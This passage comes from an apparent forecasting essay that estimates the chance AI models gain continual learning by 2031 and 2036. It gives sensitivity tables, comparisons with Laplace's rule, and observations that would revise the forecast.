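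A reasonable guess is a 30% probability that general progress is enough. In that case, assume a 70% chance of arrival by the end of 2031 and 90% by the end of 2036. The overall chances are

$$0.3 \times 70\% + 0.7 \times 37\% = 47\%$$

$$0.3 \times 90\% + 0.7 \times 53\% = 64\%$$

Some double counting is hard to avoid. For example, observers could classify a tool that searches a coding agent's old messages as either general product work or research on continual learning. These figures also depend on the assumption that nobody holds the capability back once it is feasible.

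### Which assumptions matter most

In the next table, one input changes at a time while the others stay at their central values. Each cell gives the chance under the favourable value, then under the unfavourable one.

| Input | Values tried | Chance by end of 2031 | Chance by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (central forecast) | | 47% | 64% |
| Stock of past work | 1 or 10 units | 53% or 38% | 69% or 56% |
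| Upper bound | $25 billion or $1 trillion | 59% or 38% | 82% or 51% |
| Exponent $\lambda$ | 1 or 0.4 | 53% or 40% | 71% or 56% |
| Probability that general progress is enough | 60% or 10% | 57% or 40% | 75% or 57% |
| Attention path | Certain surge or certain stagnation | 54% or 38% | 72% or 52% |
| Share of company budgets | 2% or 0.125% | 56% or 43% | 77% or 59% |

Varying the upper bound changes the ten-year chance by about 30 points, while varying each of the other inputs changes it by 13 to 20. The bound has the larger effect mostly because we know so little about it. A tenfold change in the stock has about the same effect as a tenfold change in the bound, but we have some basis for estimating the stock. A stock of 1 counts only the work of 2026, on the view that earlier models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. A stock of 10 includes decades of research on forgetting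 in small networks.

The share of company budgets affects the forecast only through the upper bound, because the rest of the formula depends on the ratio of future work to past work. If companies already spend four times as much as assumed, they will spend the $100 billion sooner. The ten-year chance would fall to 40% with unfavourable values for both the upper bound and general progress, and rise to 85% with favourable ones.

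The central forecast is probably too high for the next year or two. It gives targeted research a 9% chance of success in 2027 alone, although the best gain on Continual Learning Bench is half the required level and no test has lasted for months. If success requires at least about two more years of work, the smallest possible total rises from 2.6 units to 5. The chance of arrival then falls from 47% to 39% by the end of 2031, and from 64% to 59% by the end of 2036.

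### Comparison with forecasts that ignore attention

Laplace's rule needs no data on effort if each calendar year counts as a trial. Starting the count in 2021, the year after GPT-3 appeared, gives six years without success, and so a 42% chance of success within five years and 59% within ten. Both figures are within about five percentage points of the central forecast, but they depend on the starting date. Starting in 1990, just after researchers first described catastrophic forgetting, lowers them to 12% and 21%.

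A fairer comparison uses the same model but assumes that effort stays at its current level. This stagnation path gives a 38% chance that the capability arrives within five years and a 52% chance within ten. Predicting where attention will go therefore adds 9 percentage points to the five-year chance and 12 to the ten-year chance.

If the spillover chance builds up evenly within each five-year period, the central forecast passes 50% during 2032, the year Patel chose. This agreement doesn't confirm the date, because a different guess about the upper bound would have moved it by years. The same forecast gives about a 31% chance by the end of 2029, so Hassabis's implied date is early but plausible.

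### What should change the forecast

Some observations by the end of 2027 would justify changing a particular input. The last column shows the effect on the chance that the capability arrives by the end of 2036.

| Observation | Change | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company releases a model that updates its own parameters from use, and rivals hire for the same work | Surge becomes certain | 72% |
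| No such product appears, and no large company sets up a team | Paths return to 65%, 15% and 20% | 62% |
| New general models reach gains near 50% with ordinary context and notes | General progress is enough with 60% probability | 75% |
| Gains stay near 25% through two more generations of models | General progress is enough with 10% probability | 57% |

Seeing no surge in 2027 lowers the forecast by only two points, because continuation already has most of the remaining probability. Falling demand for environments that teach particular office programs would be stronger evidence, since by Patel's reasoning companies would stop buying these environments once their systems could learn such programs at work.

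*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, describes the kind of result to look for: an AI system that gets better at selling one product over 500 sales pitches. A higher score from a new model doesn't count. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that leading models won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting of Slay the Spire, a card game that the leading models of months earlier could barely beat. That gain wouldn't change this forecast unless a single model also got better as it played.
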